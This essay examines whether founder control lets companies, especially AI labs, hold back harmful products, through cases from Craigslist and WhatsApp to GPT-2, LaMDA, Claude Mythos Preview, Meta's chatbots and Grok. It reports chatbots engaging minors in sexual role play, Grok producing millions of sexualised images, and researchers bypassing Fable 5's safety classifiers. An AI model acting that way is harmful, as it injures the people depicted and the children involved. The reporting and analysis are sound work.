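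Craigslist still made a great deal of money. Fox Business' *Craigslist revenue fell estimated 27%* reports estimates by the research firm AIM Group that revenue peaked at $1.03 billion in 2018 and fell 27 per cent in 2019, after which the company was probably still making more than $600 million a year in profit. Recruiting Headlines' *Craigslist revenue, traffic drops again* repeats a later estimate of $302 million in revenue. Newmark and Buckmaster could almost certainly have earned much more in the good years, although the free adverts also attracted the readers that paying employers wanted to reach.

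Craigslist is a weak example of giving up profit to avoid harm, because the people who controlled it wanted to provide a public service, and free classified adverts don't protect anybody from danger. In the clearest case where it did stop selling something harmful, it was under outside pressure. It closed its adult services section in the United States in September 2010, after state attorneys general had complained for months that the adverts promoted prostitution and trafficking.

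### What "Inc." has to mean

eBay launched its own classified site in the United States in 2007, and Newmark and Buckmaster asked it to sell its craigslist shares. It refused. On January 1, 2008 they used their control of the board to adopt three defences:

1. A "poison pill", a plan that punishes any shareholder who buys more than a set amount by letting the others buy new shares cheaply. It stopped eBay from buying more of craigslist, and from selling its stake to a single buyer.
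2. A staggered board, so that shareholders elected one of the three directors each year and not all three together.
3. An offer of one new share for every five on which a shareholder gave craigslist the right to match any outside bid. The two men accepted. eBay didn't, and its stake fell from 28.4 to 24.9 per cent.

The last number was chosen to keep eBay from winning a board seat. Craigslist used cumulative voting, which lets a shareholder put all of its votes behind one candidate. If there are 100 shares and three seats, 28.4 shares give eBay 85.2 votes for its candidate. The other two shareholders have 214.8 votes, or 71.6 for each of three candidates, so eBay wins a seat. With 24.9 shares, eBay has 74.7 votes and the others have 75.1 for each of their candidates, so eBay narrowly misses a seat.

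eBay sued. William Chandler, who headed Delaware's Court of Chancery, struck down the poison pill and the share offer and upheld the staggered board. His opinion, Chandler (2010), in *eBay Domestic Holdings, Inc. v. Newmark*, applies a different standard to each.

He judged the staggered board under the lenient business judgment rule. Keeping a competitor's representative out of confidential board meetings was a good reason for it, and eBay had lost its contractual right to block the change when it chose to compete. The share offer failed the entire fairness test, which applied because Newmark and Buckmaster were on both sides of the deal. Their shares already carried restrictions on sale and eBay's did not, so eBay would have given up more for each new share than they would.

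To justify the poison pill, the directors had to show that it was a reasonable response to a real threat. Newmark and Buckmaster said they were protecting craigslist's culture of public service from what eBay might do after they died and their heirs sold their shares. Chandler found that their real aim was to punish eBay for competing. He also rejected the argument itself. He admired their wish to serve communities, but they had formed a for-profit company and taken eBay's money. Directors of such a company have to promote its value for the benefit of stockholders, and the "Inc." after its name "has to mean at least that". They could not use a poison pill to defend a policy that openly rejected this aim. *The eBay Decision* (Voss, 2010) describes the ruling as Delaware's first on a poison pill at a privately owned company.

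This ruling restricts founders less than they might think. Chandler didn't order craigslist to charge for anything, and wrote that Newmark and Buckmaster could maintain its culture as long as they held a majority. He also said that courts won't question a rational judgement that treating outsiders well eventually helps shareholders. He ruled against the two men because they used their power as directors against a minority shareholder and made no serious attempt to show that their policy paid.

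Suppose two founders with 60 per cent of the votes run an AI lab as an ordinary Delaware company. They shelve a finished model for a year because they think people might use it to attack hospitals, and they tell the board that an attack would ruin the lab. A court would almost certainly let that decision stand. But if an investor with 28 per cent then looked for a buyer who wanted the model released, and the founders issued themselves shares to push the investor off the board, the founders would probably lose in court, however dangerous the model was. Their position would also be worse if they had written that the delay would never benefit shareholders and that they didn't care.

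Public benefit status would make that kind of candour safer. The law firm Morris James' *eBay Domestic Holdings Inc. v. Newmark* (2010) draws a simpler lesson, that anyone who wants to run a company as a hobby shouldn't take money from investors who want it run differently. Rao (2015), in *eBay sells a coveted prize back to Craigslist, ending long legal tussle*, reported that Craigslist bought back eBay's stake in a confidential settlement in 2015. A lab that has spent billions of its investors' money on compute could rarely afford to buy them out.

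### WhatsApp after the sale

Jan Koum and Brian Acton, who founded the messaging service WhatsApp in 2009, disliked advertising intensely. They explained in a 2012 blog post why they wouldn't sell adverts, and charged many users a dollar a year instead. They also wanted to know as little as possible about their users. Their main investor, Sequoia Capital, which later backed SSI, doesn't seem to have forced them to change course.

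Jan Koum and Brian Acton sold WhatsApp to Facebook in 2014 for about $19 billion. Koum joined Facebook's board and promised users that nothing would change. But the founders now worked for a company that earned nearly all its money from advertising, and Zuckerberg controlled a majority of the shareholder votes. In 2016 WhatsApp started sharing users' phone numbers with Facebook, partly to improve Facebook's adverts.

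Acton left in 2017 and Koum in 2018. Acton told Forbes that the sale contract entitled him to all his remaining shares if Facebook began to make money from WhatsApp without the founders' consent. Facebook's lawyers said this hadn't happened yet. Acton decided not to fight and gave up shares worth about $850 million. He then put $50 million into the foundation behind Signal, a rival messaging service run as a nonprofit, so it has no shareholders who could profit from a sale. In June 2025, Meta announced adverts in a part of WhatsApp separate from private chats.

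Acton gave up far more of his own money than any other founder discussed here is known to have done, but this didn't keep advertising out of WhatsApp, which he no longer controlled. He and Koum had refused adverts for five years, but they couldn't bind the next owner to do the same, and the sale contract gave their shares more protection than it gave WhatsApp's users. Sutskever avoided this risk by refusing to sell SSI to Meta.

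### Companies without a controlling founder

In June 2020, two weeks after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd, three large companies limited their facial recognition business within four days of each other. IBM said it no longer offered general-purpose facial recognition. Amazon banned US police from using its facial recognition software for a year. Microsoft said it wouldn't sell the technology to US police departments until a national law governed its use.

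None of the three companies had a founder in control. IBM's founders were long dead, and Bill Gates had left Microsoft's board that March. Jeff Bezos still ran Amazon, but he had well under a fifth of the votes, and Amazon has only one class of shares. Companies without a controlling founder can therefore refuse business because of the harm it might do. Microsoft had already done so with less publicity, when it turned down a California police agency that wanted facial recognition in officers' cars and body cameras.

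These refusals sacrificed fairly little revenue, though. IBM was a minor seller of the technology, and police contracts were a tiny part of Amazon's and Microsoft's sales. Public opinion, civil rights groups and many employees also favored restraint that summer, so an executive who agreed with them ran little risk of losing the job. A year earlier, Amazon's shareholders had overwhelmingly rejected a proposal to stop selling the software to governments, which management opposed, but they didn't revolt when management changed its mind.

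The comparison counts against founder control in most of Google's and Facebook's cases, where restraint also cost the companies little or was popular. It is much weaker evidence about the China decision, because the chief executive and many investors wanted the company to stay and there was no wave of public anger to make leaving easy. A founder's votes ought to matter in that situation, but this is the only good example of it among these cases.

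Founder control doesn't seem to have made restraint last longer either. Google kept its pledge on weapons for less than seven years. Amazon extended its police ban indefinitely in 2021. In January 2024, after the US Justice Department disclosed that the FBI was starting to use Amazon's software, the company denied having relaxed the ban. IBM's record is more doubtful, since in 2023 it won a British government contract to build a biometric system that included facial recognition. IBM said this was consistent with its promise because the system would not be used for mass surveillance.

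## Which AI models have been held back, and did founder control matter?

AI labs have held back models whether or not a founder controlled the company. Anthropic kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, when the company's founders had no extra votes. Google kept its chatbot LaMDA from the public while Google's founders had a majority of the votes, but it rushed out a version once OpenAI's ChatGPT became popular.

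| Model | Control at the time | What the lab held back | How long | What ended the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (OpenAI, 2019) | Nonprofit board | The larger versions | 9 months | A planned final release |
| LaMDA (Google, 2021–23) | Two founders with most of the votes | Open public access | Almost 2 years | ChatGPT |
| Claude (Anthropic, 2022–23) | Unclear, possibly the founders | The whole model | 7 to 9 months | Probably ChatGPT |
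| Voicebox (Meta, 2023) | Founder with most of the votes | The model and its code | No known release | Nothing so far |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic, 2026) | No founder majority | General access | 2 months, until a similar model with safeguards | New safeguards |
| Muse Spark (Meta, 2026) | Founder with most of the votes | The weights | 6 months | Extra safety training and Chinese competition |

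### OpenAI and GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that writes text, but published only a much smaller version. The lab feared that people would use large language models to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", according to the statement quoted in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI, which had no product to sell.

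OpenAI then released larger versions in stages. The smallest had 124 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and the largest about 1.5 billion. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the lab used the time between stages to study risks and benefits. After releasing a version with 774 million parameters in August, OpenAI said it planned to release the full model within a few months, unless misuse or a research partner's findings changed its mind. It released the full model in November.

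MIT Technology Review reported that by then OpenAI had found no malicious use. This could mean that the delay had prevented misuse or that there was little to prevent. Other researchers had also built their own copies of the model, so some people thought that withholding it no longer achieved anything. OpenAI acknowledged that others had released larger models since August, but it kept to its schedule to give the field an example of a complete staged release.

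OpenAI lost very little by delaying the full release of GPT-2. When the lab set up a for-profit arm in 2019, some people suspected that it had been saving the model to sell. The software engineer Brian Baliat wrote that he now saw why OpenAI hadn't released the full model, according to Synced (2019). OpenAI then gave the model away, which counts against that suspicion. But nobody was pressing the board for revenue from GPT-2, so we can't tell whether the board would have resisted investors who were.

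### Google and LaMDA

Google announced LaMDA, a language model designed for conversation, in May 2021, but didn't open it to the general public. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, employees asked at a staff meeting whether Google had missed its chance. According to The Independent's *Google is not releasing its AI bot competitor to ChatGPT*, Sundar Pichai and Jeff Dean, the head of AI, answered that a company of Google's size had to move "conservatively" because of "reputational risk". They worried that the system would give answers that sounded right but were badly wrong.

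Wrong answers can harm the people who believe them, but Pichai and Dean also had Google's reputation to protect. Google had a commercial reason to delay too, since a chatbot that answers questions directly gives people less reason to click on search ads. The delay therefore only partly meets the condition that the motive was risk to others.

Google quickly became less cautious under competition. Fortune (2023) reported on February 1 that Google had told one AI team in an internal memo to "prioritize working on a response to ChatGPT". A spokesperson said at the time that the company was still testing its technology to make sure it was helpful and safe. Five days later, Google announced Bard, a chatbot powered by LaMDA. Microsoft, which was investing $10 billion in OpenAI, had planned to unveil a version of its Bing search engine with ChatGPT the next day.

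Google's worry about its reputation turned out to be reasonable. An advertisement for Bard showed it making a factual error, and Alphabet lost about $100 billion in market value in a day.

Larry Page and Sergey Brin had enough votes to let Google wait to release a chatbot, but they don't seem to have wanted it to. After ChatGPT's launch, the company declared a "code red" and asked them to help with its response, according to Search Engine Land. Their known role was to help Google catch up. Before that, their votes probably weren't needed to protect the delay, because Pichai, the hired chief executive, favoured waiting and no group of shareholders is known to have demanded a chatbot.

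The LaMDA case shows that a lab can drop its caution when a rival moves first, even if its founders are in control. Neither founder is known to have tried to keep waiting, so the case isn't evidence that a founder who tried would have failed.

### Claude before ChatGPT

Anthropic finished training the first Claude chatbot in the summer of 2022, when it had roughly 50 employees. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic* reports that Dario Amodei knew a release could make the company rich and famous, but he was worried about the consequences and decided not to release the chatbot. In February 2026 Amodei said he had feared starting an arms race in which labs would release powerful models without adequate safeguards. He called the decision "very commercially expensive", according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* (2026).

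He is probably right about the cost, since ChatGPT became the product that most people associate with AI. But nobody can calculate it, because a company of 50 people might not have had the compute to serve millions of users, and Claude might not have caught on.

Both accounts of Amodei's motive appeared long after the decision, and he benefits from a reputation for care, so they are weaker evidence than they seem. But his explanation fits the timing. According to NDTV, Anthropic launched Claude in March 2023, more than three months after ChatGPT. By then the race he had feared was under way, so he had much less reason to wait.

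Who controlled Anthropic in 2022 is less clear. Its seven co-founders owned about 10 per cent when it listed in 2026, but by the summer of 2022 it had completed only two large funding rounds. If investors had bought a fifth of the company in each round, the founders and staff would still have owned 64 per cent. The founders may well have held a majority of the votes through ordinary shares alone.

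If Anthropic's founders controlled the company at the time, Claude is the best example of restraint at a founder-controlled AI lab, because holding it back probably cost a lot and Amodei, a founder, made the decision himself. But there is no sign that investors asked for a release and he refused. They had backed a company that described itself as cautious, and before ChatGPT few people knew how much a chatbot could earn.

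### Meta's speech model

Mark Zuckerberg has held a majority of Meta's shareholder votes throughout its work on AI. In June 2023 Meta described Voicebox, a speech model trained to fill in hidden parts of recordings using the written text and the surrounding sound. A model that does this well can also imitate someone's voice.

Meta published a paper about Voicebox but kept the model and its code private. The Independent reported that Meta cited the "potential risks of misuse" without pointing to specific harms. Others had warned that criminals could use such systems to make fake news clips or impersonate someone in a scam call. Meta doesn't appear to have released Voicebox since.

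This restraint has lasted longer than any other here, but Meta gave up little by it. Meta wasn't selling synthetic voices, and it could get credit for the research by publishing it without sharing the model. It also had legal reasons to be careful after the Illinois case over users' face data. Zuckerberg isn't known to have made the decision himself. A month later Meta released the weights of Llama 2, its main language model, so he was not using his votes to keep Meta's AI private in general.

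### Meta's retreat from open models

Zuckerberg did take responsibility for Meta's next restriction. In Meta's July 2025 letter *Personal Superintelligence*, he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*, described this as a shift that might lead Meta to scale back its open releases.

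Meta launched Muse Spark, the first model from its new AI lab, in April 2026 without publishing the weights. People could use it through Meta's website and app, and selected customers could connect their own software to it. According to Fortune (2026), this made it even more closed than the models Meta's rivals sold.

Meta cited safety, according to eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against ‘Closed’ AI*. That is a serious reason, because anyone who has a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards, and the company can't recall the weights. But Meta also had a financial reason. The Decoder pointed out that Meta's enormous spending on AI had to start paying for itself, and it is hard to charge for a model that anyone can download.

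Investors may oppose publishing a model's weights because the company gives up sales by doing so. Zuckerberg didn't need protection from investors to stop giving away his best model, and a chief executive without founder control might have stopped sooner.

The restriction lasted about six months. In August 2026 Zuckerberg published an essay in favour of American open-source AI, and Meta released Muse Glimmer, a group of smaller open models that can run on a laptop. Fortune (2026) reported that he presented open models as a way to compete with Chinese labs such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. He also said Meta could resume open releases now that its new lab was "up and running", according to Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*. The reorganisation of Meta's AI work may therefore have caused some of the delay.

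In October Meta released the weights of a version with 816 billion parameters (Meta, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*, 2026). Meta said it had given the model extra safety training and that the model met the thresholds of its internal risk framework (Chen, *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*, 2026). If missing those thresholds could have stopped the release, the delay had some value, even if Zuckerberg had other reasons for it.

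Meta could also gain commercially from opening its models again. Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* recommended this in April, arguing that a high-quality free model would hurt Meta, which earns its money from advertising, much less than OpenAI and Anthropic, which need to charge for their models. Safety and profit can each explain why Meta closed the model, so we can learn little from the episode about how much profit Zuckerberg would give up for safety. But he changed the policy on open models twice in about 15 months, which shows how much freedom he has.

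### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview, it explained its decision in more detail than any of the other labs. In tests, the model had found and exploited flaws unknown to the software's makers (zero-day vulnerabilities) in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Anthropic concluded that this skill helps people defend software but could also speed up attacks if everyone had it.

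In April 2026 Anthropic therefore gave the model only to organisations that could use it for defence. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing*, these were eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

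Anthropic's own staff had been using the model since February 24, after a one-day delay while the company checked whether it might damage internal systems. This was the first time Anthropic had arranged such a review before wide internal use. Holding the model back from the public for months would have done little about dangers inside the lab, and it let Anthropic use a better model than its customers could buy.

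Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview wasn't yet speeding up AI research dramatically, but it was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model. If the judgement was wrong, keeping the model private would have helped Anthropic pull ahead of its rivals, which would have offset some of the lost sales.

### From restricted access to Fable 5

Anthropic said in April that it didn't plan to make Mythos Preview generally available, but that it hoped to release models of the same class once it had better safeguards. It planned to try the safeguards first on a less dangerous model. The programmer Simon Willison thought the security risks were credible and that giving defenders extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

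On June 9 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to everyone. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, which went only to vetted partners. In Fable 5, separate AI systems called classifiers look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and pass them to a weaker model. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. It also began keeping business customers' data for 30 days to help detect attacks, which it said hurt it with customers.

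In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, the AI critic Gary Marcus mocked the speed of the change. He wrote that the model had supposedly been too dangerous to release two months earlier, and now anyone could use it for the right price. He also noted that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the original warning.

He has a point about the speed, since Anthropic itself said its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, even if the safeguards blocked too many harmless requests. But it had said in April what would have to change before a release, and it doubled the number of people working on the safeguards in the month before the launch. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a trick that gets round the safeguards across a wide range of tasks, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test.

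Without those safeguards, Anthropic kept the strongest cyber abilities restricted. On September 1, a newer version, Mythos 5.1, was still limited to vetted partners in fields such as cybersecurity and life sciences, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). By then Anthropic had withheld those abilities from the general public for almost five months, while selling most of what the model could do.

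### A pause that Anthropic didn't choose

Three days after Fable 5 came out, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended both models for everyone. It restored Fable 5 on July 1, after a "fragile truce" with the Trump administration (Bove, 2026, *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*).

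The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models could find the same flaws, and that a new classifier now blocks the technique in more than 99 per cent of cases. Anthropic complied with the order but objected to it. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that applying the same standard to every lab "would essentially halt all new model deployments".

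The law required Anthropic to pause, so this wasn't unilateral caution, and no founder's votes could have prevented it. The pause also complicates the view that investors always want speed, because findings by researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest shareholders, helped take Anthropic's best model off the market, whether or not the researchers intended that.

### Other reasons to restrict Mythos

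Stratechery accepted that Anthropic should let defenders use Mythos Preview first, but suggested other reasons for keeping it from everyone else. Anthropic was short of compute and already struggling to serve its existing models, and a wide release would have made this worse, especially among subscribers who pay a fixed monthly price. Restricting the model also made it harder for competitors to copy by distillation (training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers). Anthropic had accused three Chinese labs of doing this through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

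The shortage of compute was probably real. When Anthropic released Fable 5, it included the model in subscription plans for only two weeks because it expected demand it might not be able to meet. But a lab short only of compute could have set a high price and sold to anyone who would pay. Anthropic instead chose users for their role in protecting software and gave them credits for the scarce model. This suggests that Anthropic decided who got access based on the security risk, while the shortage meant it gave up less by refusing everyone else.

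Anthropic said its decision to restrict the model did not stem from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks. Its leaders therefore held the model back by choice, and could have decided otherwise without breaking the policy.

### Leading a lab without controlling it

Anthropic's founders ran the company when it restricted Mythos Preview, but they could not outvote its other shareholders until the listing in November. A frontier lab can therefore hold back its best model without founder control.

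Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust had the right to choose most of the company's directors, so impatient investors would have struggled to replace Amodei. Some protection from investors may have been necessary, even though founder control was not. OpenAI, which a nonprofit foundation controls, also gives only vetted users unrestricted access to its models with strong cyber skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

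A better comparison would be a lab whose shareholders could easily dismiss its chief executive. None of the six cases involves one, and most of the leading American labs have a controlling founder, a nonprofit or a trust that shields executives from investors. The closest alternative is the facial recognition bans at Amazon, IBM and Microsoft, but those companies gave up a small line of business rather than their best product.

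In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing models they hadn't released. They had told the US government first, and they withheld their methods and the names of the algorithms. The two labs behaved the same way, although Anthropic's founders had their special share by then and a nonprofit still controlled OpenAI.

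Neither had much reason to do otherwise. Security researchers usually keep a serious flaw private until people have had time to protect themselves, and a lab that published a way to break widely used encryption would face public anger. The joint announcement also meant that neither was acting alone.

The unreleased models are harder to interpret. A lab normally has a better model in testing than the one it sells, and that model may be unfinished or too expensive to run. It counts as held back only if the lab could have released it earlier and chose not to because of the risk.

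### What the known cases leave out

Founders had a majority of the votes in three of the six cases, and possibly in a fourth. But no founder in the six cases is known to have used those votes to refuse investors who wanted a release. Pichai was already cautious at Google, Voicebox had little commercial value, and investors had reason to welcome Meta's decision to keep Muse Spark closed. So the central claim for founder control is still almost untested at AI labs.

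Six cases are too few to settle whether founder control mattered, and they probably aren't typical, since we only know about them because the labs told us. A lab that trained a dangerous model and quietly shelved it wouldn't appear in the table. Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has said so little publicly that it could have done this without anyone outside knowing.

Suppose five founder-controlled labs and five other labs each train a dangerous model, and three labs in each group withhold theirs. If all three in the second group announce it but only one founder-controlled lab does, outsiders will count three cases against one and wrongly conclude that founders are less careful. This kind of error is quite likely because private companies have fewer duties to publish than listed ones.

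Publicity can distort the count in the other direction. When a lab warns that a model is too dangerous to release, it also suggests to customers and investors that the model is powerful, so labs have a reason to announce restraint even when they give up little. A lab that never considers delaying a model has no restraint to announce. To compare the two groups fairly, we would need to know about every dangerous model that each lab finished, including those it released without hesitation.

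Only labs near the frontier have much to withhold. Anthropic's leaders could restrict Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking skills, because their lab had built it. A founder whose lab was a year behind would have had no such model in April 2026, however careful she was. By the time she had one, other companies might already be selling something similar.

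## When have controlling founders overruled caution?

Controlling founders have also overruled colleagues who wanted more caution. The best-documented cases come from Meta, because lawsuits have brought its internal emails into court. The evidence about xAI comes much more from press reports and from what the company published late or not at all.

### Cosmetic-surgery filters

Mark Zuckerberg decided against banning Instagram filters that make a user's face look surgically improved. Meta had briefly disabled the filters and convened a panel of 18 experts, who advised that they could harm teenage girls, according to Hinchliffe (2026), in *Are Instagram beauty filters harming teen girls?* Several executives opposed the filters in 2020 and planned to confront Zuckerberg about them, according to emails described in MLex's *Multiple Meta executives were against cosmetic beauty filters, Tennessee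 jury hears*. More than 30 US states later sued Meta, alleging that he had vetoed the ban despite concerns about girls' mental health, Fortune (2023) reported.

Zuckerberg doesn't dispute that he made the decision. In court in Los Angeles in February 2026, he defended it as a balance between safety and free expression. He said in testimony quoted in WYSU's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026) that Meta let people use the filters "if they wanted" but would not recommend them. Meta also stopped making such filters itself. He therefore accepted part of the advice but rejected a complete ban, which he had thought "paternalistic".

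The people who disagreed with Zuckerberg held senior jobs but could only advise him. One employee wrote to him that she respected and supported his decision, but wanted to say "for the record" that she thought it was wrong. A former executive who oversaw responsible innovation testified in August 2026 that Zuckerberg had dismissed her concerns about the filters, according to Law360's *Zuckerberg Waved Off Filter Criticism, Tenn. Jury Hears*. She added that Meta's employees generally meant well on user safety.

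### What the juries decided

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google liable for harming a young woman's mental health and awarded $6 million. The jurors didn't find Zuckerberg credible, according to Law360's *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*. The woman had blamed several features, including endless scrolling and autoplay, so the verdict doesn't show how much the filters contributed. Meta has appealed, as Associated Press' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reported.

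The states' own case ended without a verdict. On August 26, 2026, eight days into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay 52 attorneys general up to $17.1 billion, with about $12 billion guaranteed. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) reports that Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The agreement also halted the Tennessee trial, IAPP reported. The Oakland judge signed the agreement the same day, according to PPC Land (2026), so its terms now bind Meta as a court judgment.

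One of those terms bans cosmetic-procedure filters for users under 18, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). Meta may not have had to change much. Expert Institute says that Meta already blocked these filters for teenagers and that the settlement adds a block on "extreme makeup" filters.

When Meta explained the settlement, it said that some measures, such as an overnight block on teenagers' use, would work better if competing platforms adopted them too, but that disabling the filters made sense whatever competitors did (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). If that is true now, it was probably true in 2020, so competition is a poor excuse for the original decision. Zuckerberg hasn't relied on that excuse; he disagreed with the people who advised him.

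### AI companions and minors

In early 2024 Meta released AI companions, chatbots that play a character and can hold romantic conversations. New Mexico's attorney general alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its safety staff's recommendations and let minors use companions that the staff had warned could engage in sexual interactions. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) describes the internal messages that the state filed in court, none of which Zuckerberg wrote.

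Zuckerberg's position in those messages is more mixed than the allegation suggests. In January 2024, Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, objected to letting adults create romantic companions that were supposed to be under 18, and Antigone Davis, the global safety head, agreed. According to a February message, Zuckerberg also wanted to block these companions and to keep explicit conversations away from at least the younger teenagers. But a summary of a meeting that month records that he wanted Meta to be "less restrictive than proposed" and to present its policy in terms of choice and non-censorship.

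The dispute over parental controls is clearer. In March 2024 one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" to let parents turn the chatbots off, but that the AI group's leaders refused, "stating Mark decision". If the employee was right, Zuckerberg's subordinates could end the argument by citing him, even in his absence. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, also thought the approach unwise and predicted a public backlash.

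Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the state of cherry-picking documents. He said that even those showed Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots not be available to younger users and that adults not be able to create underage romantic companions. His statement answers part of the charge, but not the part about parental controls.

Meta faced a backlash over its chatbots in 2025. In April the Wall Street Journal found that they would take part in sexual role play with users of any age. In August Reuters reported that Meta's official guidelines called it acceptable for a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation. Meta said it had approved this wording in error and was changing its policies. In January 2026, two years after Sinha's objection, it suspended teenagers' access to the companions until it had built a new version.

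In March 2026, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million after finding that it had made false or misleading statements about child safety and had taken unfair advantage of children's vulnerability, DW reported. Meta said it would appeal, according to TheWrap's *Meta Found Liable in New Mexico Social Media Protections Case*. These findings about the company's conduct don't establish what Zuckerberg decided about chatbots, and the terms that California's attorney general listed for the later settlement with the states don't mention AI companions.

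### Who could have stopped Zuckerberg?

Any chief executive can reject a safety adviser's recommendation, so Zuckerberg didn't need his shareholder votes to decide about filters or chatbots. The votes made those decisions hard for anyone else to overturn. If Clegg had taken his worries to the directors and convinced them, they could have ordered a change, but Zuckerberg could then have replaced them. With about 60 per cent of the votes, he could also have defeated a shareholder resolution that every other investor supported.

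Shareholders also can't oppose a decision they don't know about. The public didn't learn of Zuckerberg's part in the 2020 filter decision until late 2023, so even ordinary investors with full voting rights could not have objected at the time. They could have held him to account once the emails came out, but Meta's ordinary investors lacked the voting power to do so.

Shareholders can still sue. Meta shareholders sued Zuckerberg and other current and former officials for $8 billion over violations of users' privacy, and the defendants settled during the trial, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg and Meta reach settlement seeking $8 billion*. But such a suit comes years after the decision, and a settlement lets the founder avoid a ruling on whether he did anything wrong.

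The August 2026 settlement creates a stronger check on how Meta treats teenagers. Meta and the states must both approve an independent auditor, whom Zuckerberg can't vote out. The auditor will have access to Meta's staff, systems and raw data, and can take concerns directly to the attorneys general. If the auditor finds a serious weakness, Meta has to write a plan to fix it, but the auditor's recommendations aren't otherwise binding. The states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential, so parents and investors may learn little from them.

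### Grok's image editing

In late December 2025 xAI made it easy for people on X, Musk's social network, to edit photos with its chatbot Grok. Users soon asked it to undress real people, mostly women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that X had once sued, examined a sample of 20,000 images. It estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

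CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" on Grok and had complained to staff about limits on its image generator a few weeks before the scandal. Three members of xAI's small safety team left around that time, though it isn't clear that they left over this dispute. CNN relied on an unnamed source for Musk's views, and xAI gave no substantive reply. The evidence that he personally overruled his safety staff is therefore weaker than at Meta, where the emails are in court and Zuckerberg has testified.

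Musk said he knew of "literally zero" naked images of minors that Grok had made. He said Grok refused illegal requests and that xAI fixed the fault at once if a hostile prompt got through. His statement and the campaign group's estimate could both be true, because an image can sexualise a child without nudity.

Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, and the British media regulator Ofcom, California's attorney general and the European Commission each opened an investigation in January. X first limited the image tool to paying users, then said on January 14 that it would stop Grok from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes.

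xAI was a private company and had not published its voting terms, but Musk had founded it, ran it and was its dominant owner. No director or investor is known to have objected in public. In the middle of the scandal the company announced that it had raised $20 billion. Its investors had probably agreed the terms earlier, but they don't seem to have made the money conditional on better safeguards.

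### Late safety documents

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, xAI and other labs promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, in February 2025. xAI published a short draft by then, but it applied only to unspecified future models. The company said it would publish a revised version within three months, but it missed that deadline and published the finished framework in August.

xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a report on its safety tests, a day after an earlier version of Grok had praised Hitler on X. xAI apologised for those posts and blamed an update to Grok's instructions. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised xAI for omitting the report, and one at Anthropic called the launch reckless. An adviser to xAI said that the company had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities. xAI published a model card about six weeks after the launch.

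The objectors worked for competitors, so they had no power over xAI and some interest in making it look bad. Their complaint was still easy to check because it concerned whether a report existed. Publishing on time was a voluntary promise that only xAI's own leaders could enforce, so the delay could happen without anyone overruling a safety department.

Few people noticed that xAI had dropped its public benefit status until CNBC reported it in August 2025. When xAI made the change, Musk was pursuing his first lawsuit against OpenAI, which accused the company of abandoning its mission to benefit humanity. A controlling founder who wanted to be restrained would have had a reason to keep the status, because it gives legal protection for a costly delay.

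### The pause letter

In March 2023, before xAI had a model to release, Musk signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on dangers from powerful technology. The letter called on all AI labs to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Musk had incorporated xAI in Nevada less than two weeks before the letter appeared.

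Signing the letter while starting xAI was not necessarily hypocritical, because the letter called for all labs to pause together. Someone could sincerely prefer a general pause, expect it not to happen, and start a lab in the meantime. But a six-month pause would have hardly slowed Musk, because xAI had no model, and it would have given him time to catch up. His signature is therefore weak evidence of how he would use control of a lab when waiting would put it at a disadvantage. xAI's later releases are better evidence, and they don't suggest that he waits longer than his rivals.

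### OpenAI's flattering update

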